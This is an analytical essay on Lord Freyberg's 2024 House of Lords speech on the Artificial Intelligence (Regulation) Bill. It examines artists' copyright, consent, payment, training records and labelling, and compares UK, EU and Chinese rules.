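# Lord Freyberg and Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, 2024

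## Lord Holmes's bill and the debate of 22 March 2024

Lord Freyberg is a British hereditary peer who trained as an artist and sat in the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, as a crossbencher, a member of no party group. On 22 March 2024 the Lords debated the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced the bill to create a UK AI Authority and to make AI developers account for the material they train on. Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024), a transcript on a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists Freyberg's speech as running from 11:01 to 11:07. He spoke about how visual artists are affected by generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content after learning from large collections of existing work. He made no other speech on the bill.

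UK Parliament's *Lord Freyberg* lists Freyberg as a member of the House of Lords from 7 March 1994 to 29 April 2026. He inherited his title from his father, and when Parliament removed most hereditary peers in 1999, his fellow hereditary peers elected him to one of the 90 seats they could still fill. He studied ceramics at Camberwell College of Arts and later fine art at the Slade, and has worked as a freelance editor in film and television. When he opened a debate on the craft industry in June 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Craft Industry* (2025), he declared his interests as a former craft practitioner and an artist member of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), a non-profit that manages visual artists' rights. In March 2024 he began by declaring only "a background in the visual arts", and mentioned his DACS membership when he cited the society's survey of artists,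 which supplied most of his figures.

Freyberg had spoken about data and AI before. In May 2018 he backed Lord Mitchell's amendment on the commercial use of NHS patient records. Mitchell complained that technology companies were building valuable algorithms from those records and leaving the health service little in return. In the text that Parallel Parliament reproduces, Freyberg asked how much of its data the country was commercialising, and to whom. In July 2023 he spoke on AI in healthcare and warned, as Parallel Parliament records, that biased training data could lead to discriminatory decisions and that regulators needed proper resources. He had therefore already raised the question of who gains when a company trains on other people's material, though on behalf of patients.

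### What a second reading decides

A private member's bill comes from an individual member of either House rather than from the government, and few become law. Members of the Lords enter a ballot for early places in the queue, and Holmes wrote in his announcement, *Private Members' Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that his bill came out near the top. A high place secures debating time but little else. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist who welcomed the bill, told the House that it could become law only if the government took it over.

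At second reading, peers debate a bill's general principles and can suggest changes, but the text is not amended until a later stage. Freyberg asked for things the bill lacked, and someone would have had to turn each request into an amendment afterwards.

### How training uses existing pictures

An image generator such as Midjourney is trained on a very large collection of pictures paired with captions or other text, much of it gathered from the web. Usually, the developer adds random noise to each picture and trains the model to remove it, using the text as a guide. After many millions of repetitions, the model can start with pure noise and produce a new picture based on a user's written request. It does not ordinarily store a collection of the original pictures.

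A developer has to copy original works to train a model on them, and UK law lets the owner of a work control copying unless an exception applies. Whether commercial training required the owner's permission was disputed in March 2024, and Freyberg told the House that the legal position "remains unclear". Copyright does not protect an artist's style as such, so an illustrator whose style a model can imitate may have no claim over the imitation and has to object to the copying done for training.

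### The nine clauses

The bill is five pages long. Clause 1 of the text Holmes introduced on 22 November 2023, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, directs the Secretary of State to create the AI Authority and lists eleven functions for it. Most concern other regulators. The Authority would make sure "relevant regulators" took account of AI and took a similar approach to it, look for gaps in regulatory responsibilities, coordinate a review of existing legislation, and monitor how well the whole framework worked, including how far it supported innovation. It would also assess risks across the economy, scan for new trends in the technology, support testbeds, accredit independent AI auditors, educate businesses and the public, and promote compatibility with foreign rules.

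Nothing in that list would have let the Authority license a model, fine a company or decide a complaint. Holmes intended this, and told the House he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". The item on reviewing legislation gives product safety, privacy and consumer protection as examples. It does not mention copyright, although its wording could include it.

Clause 2 sets out principles to which the Authority "must have regard". The first five describe what regulation should deliver:

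- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Three more concern any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, which should be transparent about it, test it thoroughly, and comply with the law, including the law on data protection, privacy and intellectual property. Under another five, AI itself should comply with equalities legislation, be inclusive by design, avoid unlawful discrimination (including discrimination arising from the input data), meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and generate data that others can find and reuse. The last principle is that any burden should be proportionate to the benefits, with the UK's international competitiveness among the considerations. All of this is phrased as guidance for the Authority and puts no duty on companies, so a company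 that ignored an artist's copyright would not have broken clause 2.

Clause 3 would have the Authority work with other regulators on "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test new products on real consumers, on a small scale and under supervision. Britain pioneered these for financial technology in 2016, and much of the clause's vocabulary, such as "authorised firms" and "regulated activities", comes from finance. Under clause 4, any business using AI would have to designate an AI officer responsible for its safe, ethical and unbiased use, and company reports would have to cover the officer's activities. Holmes said the role need not be a full-time job, so that a start-up could manage it. Clause 5, on training records, consent and labelling, was the most directly relevant to artists.

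Clause 6 requires long-term public engagement. Holmes called it "probably the most important clause in the Bill" because he thought people would not trust AI that nobody had consulted them about. Clause 7 defines AI broadly and includes generative AI, which it describes as "deep or large language models" that can produce "text and other content". This is presumably meant to include image generators, but they are not language models, so the definition covers them only through the word "deep" and the phrase "other content". It therefore fits the systems that worried Freyberg only loosely. Clause 8 governs how ministers make regulations and allows those regulations to create offences and fines. Clause 9 applies the Act to the whole of the UK from the day it passes.

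That early start date is misleading, because AI developers would have had practically no new duties on the day after royal assent. The bill left nearly all the real duties to regulations that ministers would write later. The Secretary of State "must by regulations" create the Authority, require AI officers and impose the duties in clause 5, but the bill sets no deadline. The Authority's own duties under clauses 3 and 6 could not begin until it existed.

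The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee checks whether bills give ministers too much power. Three months before the debate, in its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023), it called the measure "a framework bill" and warned the House that ministers could rewrite significant parts of it. They could change the Authority's functions, the principles and the definition of a sandbox, and could dissolve the Authority. The committee acknowledged that private members draft bills without the departmental officials and professional drafters who help ministers, but said it applied the same standards to every bill.

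Both Houses would have had to approve regulations under clauses 1 and 2, and any that created offences, fees or fines. Other regulations, including those on training data if they carried no penalties, would have taken effect unless either House voted to annul them. Clause 8 required ministers only to lay regulations in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland before making them, though Holmes told the Lords that regulations would have to "go through" those legislatures.

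### The government's approach in 2024

The bill departed from the Conservative government's existing policy. In a March 2023 White Paper, a formal statement of policy, ministers had proposed the five principles for AI that open clause 2 of the bill, and left existing regulators to apply them within their own fields. A "central function" inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would coordinate the regulators and watch for gaps, and the government would create no new statutory body.

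Viscount Camrose, the minister who answered the debate, defended this as quicker and easier to adapt, since regulators could act at once under their existing powers. The government had announced £10 million to build their expertise in AI, and had asked key regulators to publish their plans by 30 April. But Camrose expected that regulators would eventually need a statutory duty to have regard to the principles, and said that every country would have to legislate once it better understood the risks of the most capable systems. He thought acting too early could produce rules that were ineffective, disproportionate or soon out of date. He also promised an update on copyright "soon".

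The two sides were closer on the structure of regulation than they sounded in the debate. They agreed on the principles, on sandboxes and on the need for somebody to coordinate, but disagreed about whether to put them into law now. Camrose's case for waiting is reasonable for general-purpose models whose risks were still unclear. It is weaker for copyright, because artists were complaining about what had already happened to their work.

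### Holmes's case for legislating

Holmes gave social, democratic and economic reasons for the bill. He wanted the public to benefit from the improvements AI could bring to education and healthcare. Around 40% of the world's democracies were holding elections that year, with deepfakes in circulation. He also cited a forecast by the accountancy firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and said Britain should claim its share. That figure is an estimate of what AI might be worth, and doesn't show whether an AI Authority would bring more of the money to Britain. For that he relied on a general claim that well-judged regulation attracts investment, and his best example was the spread of financial sandboxes to more than 50 jurisdictions.

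Holmes's case was stronger on harm to individuals. He asked peers to imagine being turned down for a job or a loan, or missing out on a liver transplant, because of an AI system they did not know was in use. He pointed out that a rejected job applicant had no obvious regulator to go to. The government's own principles included redress, and Holmes argued that principles good enough for a White Paper also belonged in statute. A year later, Holmes (2025) wrote in *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* that the bill had grown out of questions about public trust and how to make the most of AI's opportunities.

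Holmes had met 25 organisations that together represented tens of thousands of creators, and he said in his speech that they wanted to take part in the AI transformation "in a consented, negotiated, paid-for manner". He repeated a complaint from Dan Guthrie, head of the Alliance for Intellectual Property, that companies worth trillions were taking creators' work without consent or payment while fiercely protecting their own. "This Bill will change that," Holmes said. The Bill had a clause on consent but none on payment, an omission Freyberg raised within the hour.

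### The range of the debate

Twenty members spoke, and most liked the bill. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher, valued its simplicity and thought self-regulation under an independent regulator might work. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, wanted a dedicated and well-funded regulator because he feared catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Baroness Finlay of Llandaff spoke about diagnosis and Lord Young of Cookham about schools. The Bishop of Worcester spoke about human dignity and asked why taxpayers should bear the cost of overseeing very rich companies. Baroness Kidron asked for the principles to cover children's rights and employment. The doubters were mainly Conservatives. Baroness Stowell of Beeston could not support the bill because she opposed creating an AI Authority, Lord Vaizey of Didcot thought it was the wrong time to create one, and Lord Ranger of Northwood did not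 believe a single body could manage the technology. Baroness Moyo supported the bill but thought it focused too much on risk and too little on investment. For Labour, then in opposition, Baroness Twycross welcomed the principles and was "open-minded" about the solution.

Peers on both sides of the argument about the Authority raised copyright. Stowell, who opposed the bill's central proposal, said there was "a clear case for government action now" on technology firms that used works without permission or payment. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, wanted new rights to protect artists, writers and performers, and Twycross said developers should seek permission, pay creators and credit them. Copyright was one of several subjects in each of these speeches. Only Freyberg devoted his whole speech to visual artists, and both Clement-Jones and Twycross mentioned his speech when they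 wound up for their parties.

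## Freyberg's case for protecting and paying artists

Freyberg wanted the law to stop developers from training image generators on artists' work without asking, crediting or paying the artists. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates, he argued that the models make large sums for their owners, most of them American, while artists earn little and depend partly on copyright royalties, the fees people pay to reproduce their work. He concluded that a company that builds a product out of artists' work should compensate them, credit them and let them opt out. This argument depended on companies actually using artists' work. Midjourney had published no list of the pictures it trained on, so he looked for evidence elsewhere.

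### The Midjourney lists

Around the turn of 2024, a Google spreadsheet called "Midjourney Style List" spread on X. The Art Newspaper reported that it and related lists named more than 16,000 artists, including Frida Kahlo, Walt Disney and Yayoi Kusama. Jon Lam, an artist at Riot Games, posted screenshots of a chat in which Midjourney's developers appeared to discuss loading artists' names and styles from Wikipedia and other sources. In one, Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, apparently welcomed the addition of 16,000 artists. In another, somebody joked that developers could use scraped datasets and then conveniently forget what they had trained on.

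Freyberg's wording follows the newspaper's closely, but he told the story with more certainty. The Art Newspaper wrote that the spreadsheet had "supposedly" come from Midjourney's developers. Freyberg told the House that the lists had leaked by accident and that the artists were "non-consenting", though he kept the word "allegedly" for the training. Kahlo died in 1954 and Disney in 1966, so only whoever now holds their rights could have consented.

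Freyberg's figure of 16,000 comes from the longer of two lists, and many names appear on both. The shorter list has roughly 4,700 names. A group of American artists filed it as a court exhibit in November 2023, in a lawsuit against Midjourney and other companies, and The Art Newspaper describes it as 25 pages of names referenced in training images. The exhibit is safer to cite because anyone can read it in the court file, although it is still only one side's evidence. The figure of 16,000 depends on screenshots of a chat and on a spreadsheet that, if it was theirs, Midjourney's developers quickly restricted.

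Neither list proves whose pictures Midjourney copied. A model can connect a name with a style only if its training data include pictures captioned with that name. So if Midjourney can imitate an illustrator on request, it has very probably learned from pictures labelled with the illustrator's name, though some of those may be other people's imitations. A name on a spreadsheet is weaker evidence than a successful imitation, since a developer could copy the name from Wikipedia without checking whether the model had learned anything about the artist. The lists are better evidence of intent, because if they are genuine, Midjourney wanted customers to be able to request living artists' styles by name.

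An artist needs the dataset to show that a company copied a particular painting. The plaintiffs in the American lawsuit allege that Midjourney trained on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion images from the web, whose makers asked people to use it only for academic research. LAION-5B was public, and the website haveibeentrained.com lets artists search training images for their own work. The dataset would have supported Freyberg's case better than the spreadsheet did.

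### What the courts have decided

The legal position that Freyberg called unclear depends partly on an exception in UK law that lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission, but only for non-commercial research. The government had planned a much wider exception that would have covered AI companies, but DACS's *AI & Artists* records that ministers scrapped the plan in February 2023. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on unlicensed pictures therefore seems to take a legal risk. However, much of the training happens elsewhere, which is a problem for artists.

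That difficulty undid the main British case, which Getty Images, a company that licenses photographs, brought against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court (2025) heard the case in June and ruled on 4 November. Tobitt (2025) reported for Press Gazette that Getty withdrew a key part of its claim during the trial because it had no evidence that anyone had trained or developed Stable Diffusion in the UK.

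Getty still had a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an infringing copy that someone else has made. Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed. In a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, she found that the model stores none of the works and that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

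In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal, since the point could affect AI models and software well beyond this case. The law firm Burges Salmon says a key question is whether a model must contain a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. Getty went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. A win would help British rights holders act against models that companies train abroad and bring into the UK. But the appeal has limits, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates. Getty is no longer asking any court to rule on training in Britain, and the law firm Paul, Weiss found "very little clarity" on this in the High Court's judgment.

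So Freyberg's word still describes British law on training in late 2026. Under the High Court's ruling, if an American company copied a British illustrator's pictures in America to train a model, the illustrator would have to bring any claim about the training in America. A UK right to payment would not cover that training either unless Parliament extended it to models trained abroad, and Freyberg did not discuss this.

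The American artists' case against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt, filed in 2023, has moved slowly. That October a judge dismissed part of the claim as "defective in numerous respects". In November the artists filed again, adding more plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, the video company Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick ruled that they had alleged enough for copyright claims to proceed against all four companies. He did not decide whether the training was lawful, or whether fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, protects the companies.

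In the meantime, some artists have tried to protect themselves with Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago. It alters a picture's data so that people see no change but a model detects a very different style. Glaze is imperfect, and it cannot protect copies that developers already hold.

### Who earns what

To show how profitable the models were, Freyberg said that Midjourney "was valued at around $10.5 billion in 2022". He gave no source, and The Art Newspaper's report on the list has no such figure. Midjourney describes itself as self-funded, so there was no obvious sale of shares from which to work out a price. A valuation is also an estimate of what a company would sell for, which can be high when profits are small or absent. The argument is better without this unsupported figure and hardly needs it, because a company that owes an artist for copying a picture owes the money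 whether or not it makes a profit.

His claim that artists are low-paid is sound. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that people whose main occupation is visual art had a median self-employed income of £12,500 a year, while a full-time worker on the minimum wage earned £23,795. Many artists took other jobs, and 46% of those jobs were unrelated to creative work. DACS commissioned and paid for the study, which CREATe describes as independent.

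The study also found that median self-employed income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. AI can't explain most of that fall, because image generators only reached the public in 2022. Artists were already poor, which makes them more vulnerable to AI, but paying them when their work is used to train it would not address the older causes of their low incomes.

Freyberg added that two-thirds of UK artists were considering leaving the profession. Again he named no source, and the figure is not among the key findings that DACS published from its survey. He said this between a sentence on royalties and a quotation from the survey, so a listener could easily have taken it for a finding about AI. Without knowing who was asked, or when, nobody can tell whether AI affected the answers.

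Lord Freyberg did not distinguish between losing the fee an artist might have charged a developer for copying a picture and losing a job that a client now gives to a machine. The commercial photographer he quoted was worried about losing jobs, and saw little point in training for years if a model could learn from the photographer's own work and then do it instead. A licence fee makes up for the lost copying fee, but it makes up for a lost job only if it is large enough to replace a commission. A model could still take the photographer's clients even if it had learned entirely from pictures whose owners had agreed and been paid.

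### Artists who want to use AI

Freyberg said at the start, and again at the end, that he wanted regulatory clarity so that artists could explore AI's creative potential. He did not ask for them to be shielded from it altogether. He said that two-thirds of artists gave ethical and legal concerns as a barrier to using AI. He described an artist who had used generative AI in part of a work and tried to release it through a big international platform. The platform was unwilling to take on the liability, so it asked the artist to remove the AI component.

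This is a single story without names, and Freyberg said only that the liability came with "an unregistered product". Still, a distributor has a reason to refuse such work, because it can't tell who might sue if it doesn't know what the model was trained on, and it loses very little by refusing. Artists then lose twice, because their pictures may have been used to train the model and they can't sell what they make with it. Licensed training data would ease both problems, which is the best reason to think that stricter copyright rules could increase artists' use of AI.

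DACS says a third of the artists in its survey already used AI in their practice or for related tasks. A lack of training, as well as the law, held back the others. In *AI and Artists*, Selhi (2024), DACS's head of policy, reports that 96% of respondents had no formal training in AI and that many felt they lacked the skills. DACS asked the government to regulate AI and encourage training in it. Freyberg did not mention training in his speech.

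### The DACS survey

Most of Freyberg's evidence about artists' opinions came from this survey, which DACS ran at the end of 2023 and published in January 2024. DACS's *New survey shows 89% of UK artists want the Government to better…* gives these results:

| Respondents who | Share |
|---|---|
| worry about their work being used to train AI | 74% |
| think developers should ask them first | 95% |
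| want credit when their work trains AI | 93% |
| want payment when their work trains AI | 94% |
| would join a licensing scheme that pays them | 84% |
| want government safeguards and regulation | 89% |

Freyberg quoted only the first and last of these figures, although the ones on permission and payment would have supported his case better. At least a fifth of respondents were not worried about training but still wanted developers to ask permission. They seem to want this more out of principle, or for money, than out of fear.

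DACS ran the survey on SurveyMonkey and shared the link through its mailing list and social media, according to DJS Research's *Almost nine in ten artists want the UK government to bring in…* (2024). It received 1,000 responses, 94.2% from artists and the rest from their representatives or beneficiaries. The Independent's *Visual artists need better protection from AI, group warns* reported that the poll went to all 180,000 of DACS's artist members worldwide. If so, there was about one response for every 180 members, and some may have come from outside the UK, despite the headline about "UK artists".

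The DACS survey probably overstates how worried artists are, by an unknown amount, because respondents chose to take part through an open link. An illustrator who has just lost a client to an image generator has more reason to fill in a form about AI than a sculptor who never thinks about it. If DACS had surveyed 1,000 random members and nearly all had answered, the results would probably have been within about three percentage points of the truth for its membership, but an open link gives no such margin. Selhi reports that 85% of the artists had practised for more than ten years, so the survey is also weak evidence about people starting out.

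The DACS survey shows that a sizeable group of established artists shared these complaints, and 352 respondents described their experience in comments, but it cannot show that 89% of Britain's artists want regulation. Freyberg went further beyond the evidence when he cited that figure as proof that artists "support these measures". The respondents had backed safeguards and regulation in general, which for many included personal data, misinformation and deepfakes. DACS's published findings include no question about Holmes's bill.

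DACS has an interest in the survey's results because it collects royalties for artists, and a licensing scheme for AI training would give it more to collect. Selhi is open about this, and writes that artists see royalties "through a licensing mechanism from DACS" as a step in the right direction. This interest does not make the results false, and an artists' organisation is an obvious choice to survey artists. But DACS wrote the questions, chose who received them and recommended a remedy it would help run.

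### A right to be paid

Freyberg's main criticism of the bill was that it had no clause on paying creators or rights holders when their work is used to train AI. He said artists "would have welcomed a specific clause on remuneration", with an obligation to pay the owners of copyright material.

A right to refuse helps rights holders get paid only if developers need their work. A picture agency with millions of photographs can demand payment, but a developer loses nothing by leaving out one illustrator's pictures from among billions. Consent alone could therefore lead to contracts for large rights holders, while individual artists choose between exclusion and whatever terms they are offered. This is the case for a separate duty to pay, though Freyberg did not spell it out.

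Freyberg also did not say how the payment would work. DACS had recommended blanket licences and levies, which both avoid billions of separate negotiations, and it says many other countries use them. Under a blanket licence, a developer pays a collecting society one fee for everything in its repertoire, and the society divides the money among its members. A levy is a charge the law imposes on a product or activity, and the proceeds go to creators as a group.

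Each artist might receive very little. If a developer paid one penny for every image in a collection the size of LAION-5B, it would spend £58.5 million, and an artist with 500 pictures in the collection would receive £5. A scheme could pay more for work that customers ask for by name, but somebody would have to measure how often they do so.

Levies also usually compensate creators for copying that the law allows anyway, so artists are paid but lose the right to refuse consent. Selhi wants artists to be able to authorise each use and wants legislation that guarantees fair payment, and Freyberg asked for both as well. A blanket licence that artists can decline to join would come closest to meeting both demands, and 84% of DACS's respondents said they would join a scheme that paid them.

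### The replies

Two of the three front-bench speakers took up Freyberg's points. Lord Clement-Jones said that creators were "up in arms" about the lack of government support for their rights, and that it had been a pleasure to hear Freyberg on the subject. He wanted new personality rights. These usually cover a person's name, image or voice, so unlike copyright, they might help an artist whose name customers type into a generator.

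Baroness Twycross credited Freyberg with highlighting payment and attribution. She demanded that developers pay creators, which went further than the bill. She spoke for a party that expected to be in government soon, but did not promise a law on payment.

Baroness Stowell had asked the minister, Viscount Camrose, for reassurance on copyright. He called intellectual property "a profoundly important subject" and was confident that the government's promised update would address many of the issues peers had raised. He did not mention Freyberg or say whether artists should be paid. Holmes, closing the debate, repeated that the material going into AI should be "paid for" wherever applicable, but he did not offer to add the clause Freyberg wanted.

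## Training records, consent, labels, redress and the regulator

Besides payment, Freyberg asked for training records, consent, labels and a way for artists to challenge misuse. The bill dealt with all four, though seldom exactly as he described. Most of the relevant provisions are in clause 5 of UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which would require the Secretary of State to impose duties by regulation after consulting the AI Authority. Anyone "involved in training AI" would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent for all of it and were complying with copyright. Suppliers would have to give customers warnings and labels, and businesses using AI would have to open their systems to auditors accredited by the Authority.

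The drafting is rough. The duties on suppliers and on businesses using AI appear in a list that opens with "any person involved in training AI must", so the sentence becomes ungrammatical halfway through. The intention is clear enough, and a short amendment would have fixed the wording.

| Freyberg asked for | The bill offered | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| A record of every work used | A record of all third-party data and IP, for the Authority | 5(1)(a)(i) |
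| Informed consent, and an option to opt out | Informed consent, opt-in or opt-out as ministers chose | 5(1)(a)(ii), 5(2) |
| A brand on AI-generated works for sale | Health warnings and labels for customers | 5(1)(a)(iii) |
| Redress for every individual creator | A principle for the Authority to consider | 2(1)(a)(v) |
| Credit and payment | Nothing | None |

### Records

Freyberg called it "critical" to keep a record of every work that AI applications use, mainly so that somebody could check whether the artist had given permission. He said, correctly, that British law did not make developers disclose their training material, and he wanted the UK to adopt a requirement like those emerging in China and the EU. DACS's *AI [Regulation] Bill debated in House of Lords* highlighted this demand and the one for payment on the day of the debate. Neither Freyberg nor DACS mentioned that clause 5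 of the bill already contained a duty to keep such records. As written, the clause went further than he had asked, because developers would also have had to hand the record over.

Developers would have given the record of their training data to the Authority, but the bill gave artists no right to see it. The Authority had no duty to publish the record or to tell an artist whether a particular picture was in it. An artist might have tried a freedom of information request, but public bodies can often withhold trade secrets, which is how developers tend to regard their training data.

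The bill also left open what a record had to contain. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and such a list can be complete without naming any artists. Holmes told the House that developers could do the reporting "efficiently and effectively using the very technology itself". That is plausible for compiling the addresses, but it is much harder to match each address to the picture's owner, which must be done before anyone can check permission.

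Freyberg's foreign precedents were real, but neither gave artists the kind of record he wanted. Under the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), companies must use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. They must explain those sources to inspectors who ask, and the inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. More detailed rules appeared three weeks before Freyberg spoke, in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee. A company that gathers its own training data must have "collection records" and must not collect anything that others have expressly declared off limits, for example in the website file that lists what automated crawlers should skip. The committee also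 recommended that companies publish a summary of the parts of their data that involve intellectual property, and answer outsiders' questions about them.

China turned this document into a national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) retains the provision on collection records, but its section on intellectual property no longer recommends a public summary. To check the records, an assessor picks at least 1,000 self-collected items at random and looks for details such as a timestamp and a source, then examines 100 items for material that others had declared off limits. The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University, think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are. A Chinese illustrator can complain to the company through a channel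 it must provide, but has no right under the standard to inspect the records.

The EU requires a public document, but a much less detailed one. Under its AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum:

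- For public datasets, the developer names and links to each large one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public data it used for that type of content.
- For material it scraped from the web itself, it lists the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- For data it licensed commercially, it says only that it did so and whether the content was text, images or something else.

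Developers do not have to list individual works. The Commission decided that listing them would go beyond the "summary" the Act requires, and it wanted to protect trade secrets. If a website is not on the list, its owner can ask whether the developer scraped it, but the Commission only recommends that developers answer.

This summary is most useful to artists whose pictures are in a public dataset, because they can follow the link and search the dataset. If a developer scraped a large portfolio site, the summary would probably list the site but not the artists whose pictures were taken. An illustrator's own website would rarely be big enough to be listed.

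The duty became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained its powers over these models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not check whether particular works went into a model. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on sale before August 2025.

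Holmes's bill would therefore have required far more information than the EU does, but far fewer people would have been able to see it. Freyberg wanted artists to be able to check permission, which requires a complete and searchable record.

### Consent

Freyberg welcomed the bill's requirement of informed consent, which he thought would give artists some say over how developers use their work "and on what terms". But earlier in the speech he had said it was only fair to give artists "the option to opt out". An opt-out system lets a developer use a picture unless the owner objects, whereas an opt-in system requires the owner's agreement first. Clause 5(2) allowed ministers to choose either system, and to choose differently for different cases.

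The choice matters because most owners will never say anything. If silence means no, the developer has to find the owners and persuade them, whereas if it means yes, artists have to discover that training is going on, work out how to object, and do so with every developer. They have to object before training finishes, since a developer can't easily remove one picture's influence from a finished model. Artists also don't control every copy of their work. Whoever runs a website controls the signal that tells crawlers to keep out, so an illustrator can't set it for a picture on a publisher's page.

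Somebody has to sort the owners who are willing to have their pictures used from those who aren't. The developer is better placed to do this than the artist, because it knows which pictures it has collected and the artist usually doesn't. There is still a serious argument for opt-out, since a developer that wants billions of pictures can't write to every owner, many owners are untraceable, and plenty of them would not mind.

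The 25 creative organisations had made these complaints to Holmes before the debate, telling him that developers were ignoring requests not to use content and that "retrospective 'forgetting' is not possible" (Holmes, 2024). A year later, in *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, Holmes (2025) repeated creators' warning that opting out would be "incredibly time-consuming and technically difficult", and offered clause 5 as the remedy. But clause 5(2) would have let a minister introduce an opt-out, and the government was by then consulting on one.

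Two parts of the text might have restrained that minister. Consent had to be "informed", and it is hard to see how an artist who has never heard of a dataset gives informed consent by saying nothing. Developers also had to comply with "all applicable IP and copyright obligations", so an opt-out under this clause would not have replaced a licence where copyright already required one. That protection depended on existing law, and whether the law required a licence for training was in dispute.

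Freyberg probably used "opt out" loosely, to mean that artists should be able to refuse. He said consent must come before training, and nearly all the artists in the DACS survey wanted developers to ask first. If he wanted opt-in, the bill needed an amendment to delete "or implied (opt-out)".

### Labels

The survey also found artists who feared that human-made work would lose any distinctive market value. Freyberg wanted the government to ensure that AI-generated works on commercial sale "are branded as such", which would also protect buyers from false claims. Labels help artists only if buyers will pay more for human work, but without them buyers can't easily tell which work is human-made.

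The bill's version was broader and harsher. Anyone supplying "a product or service involving AI" would have had to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labelling, and a chance to give or withhold consent in advance. Clause 7 defined AI so widely that this could have covered a bank's fraud checks or a camera's autofocus. Customers soon stop reading a warning they see everywhere. The duty could also have missed some of the images that worried Freyberg, because someone who posts a generated picture online for free has no customers to warn.

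Lord Ranger objected specifically to the health warnings. He thought they would hinder work with industry to build trust in the technology, although he strongly supported educating the public about where and how companies use AI. His objection has less force against Freyberg's proposal, because a "Made with AI" label shows where a picture came from without implying, as a health warning does, that it might harm the buyer.

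The minister, Viscount Camrose, objected instead that labelling technology was at "an early stage", that nobody had yet proved any of it feasible at scale, and that it would be wrong to require labels by law until the government better understood the benefits and risks. This is a fair objection to requiring hidden marks that software can detect, since people may strip them out by accident or on purpose. It is a weaker objection to a rule that sellers must tell the truth about what they sell, because a gallery can print "AI-generated" beside a picture without any new technology. An inspector might still need new technology to catch a gallery that lies.

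Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The European Commission says more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so it is too early to know how well they work. The rules fall short of what Freyberg wanted, because an AI-made fantasy illustration that nobody would mistake for a photograph needs a machine-readable mark but not necessarily a label that a buyer can see.

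### Redress

Freyberg told the House that many creators work alone, and that "every individual" needed clear ways to challenge misuse of their rights. The bill offered them little, because it made redress only a principle for the Authority to consider, and the Authority could not decide complaints. Ministers could have created fines for companies, but these would not have compensated artists.

Holmes seems to have thought of redress mainly as something for people subject to automated decisions. His 2025 report cites the bill's redress principle when explaining how the bill would help a benefit claimant and a job seeker, but cites only clause 5 for a photographer whose work developers have taken.

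Artists could already go to court, and in England they can use a small claims track for intellectual property disputes worth up to £10,000 without a lawyer. But a claimant has to show that the developer copied a particular picture, and a lone artist lacks the evidence. Access to the training record would probably have helped such a claimant more than a new tribunal, but the bill did not give artists that access.

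Foreign rules have not solved this either. China requires companies to provide a complaints channel, so the company judges complaints against itself, at least at first. The EU has a tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but the European Commission points rights holders with disputes over training data to mediation and ordinary remedies in national law.

### The dispute over the AI Authority

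Freyberg called for "regulatory clarity" and commended the bill for providing "much-needed regulation", but he never mentioned the AI Authority. Clause 5, as Holmes had drafted it, depended on the Authority. Developers would have to send it their records and assure it about consent, and it would accredit the auditors who could test those assurances.

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, gave the most careful argument for it. He wanted consistent standards across markets, and recalled that 19th-century courts had sometimes gone wrong by making separate rules for each one. He thought the oversight should be independent and open, which a small unit inside a ministry could not be. But he preferred self-regulation to another large statutory regulator like the one for financial markets, which he thought would make investors "recoil in horror".

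Lord Fairfax of Cameron wanted a dedicated regulator that would have been a much stronger body. He listed "wholesale copyright infringement and data-scraping" among the dangers of AI, alongside bioterrorism and human extinction, and suspected that the government had given in to the technology companies. He said the existing AI Safety Institute tested models but was not a regulator. Holmes had just assured the House that his Authority would not be much bigger in scope than the unit the government was already planning. If the bill had reached its detailed stages, Thomas and Fairfax might well have tried to amend it in opposite directions.

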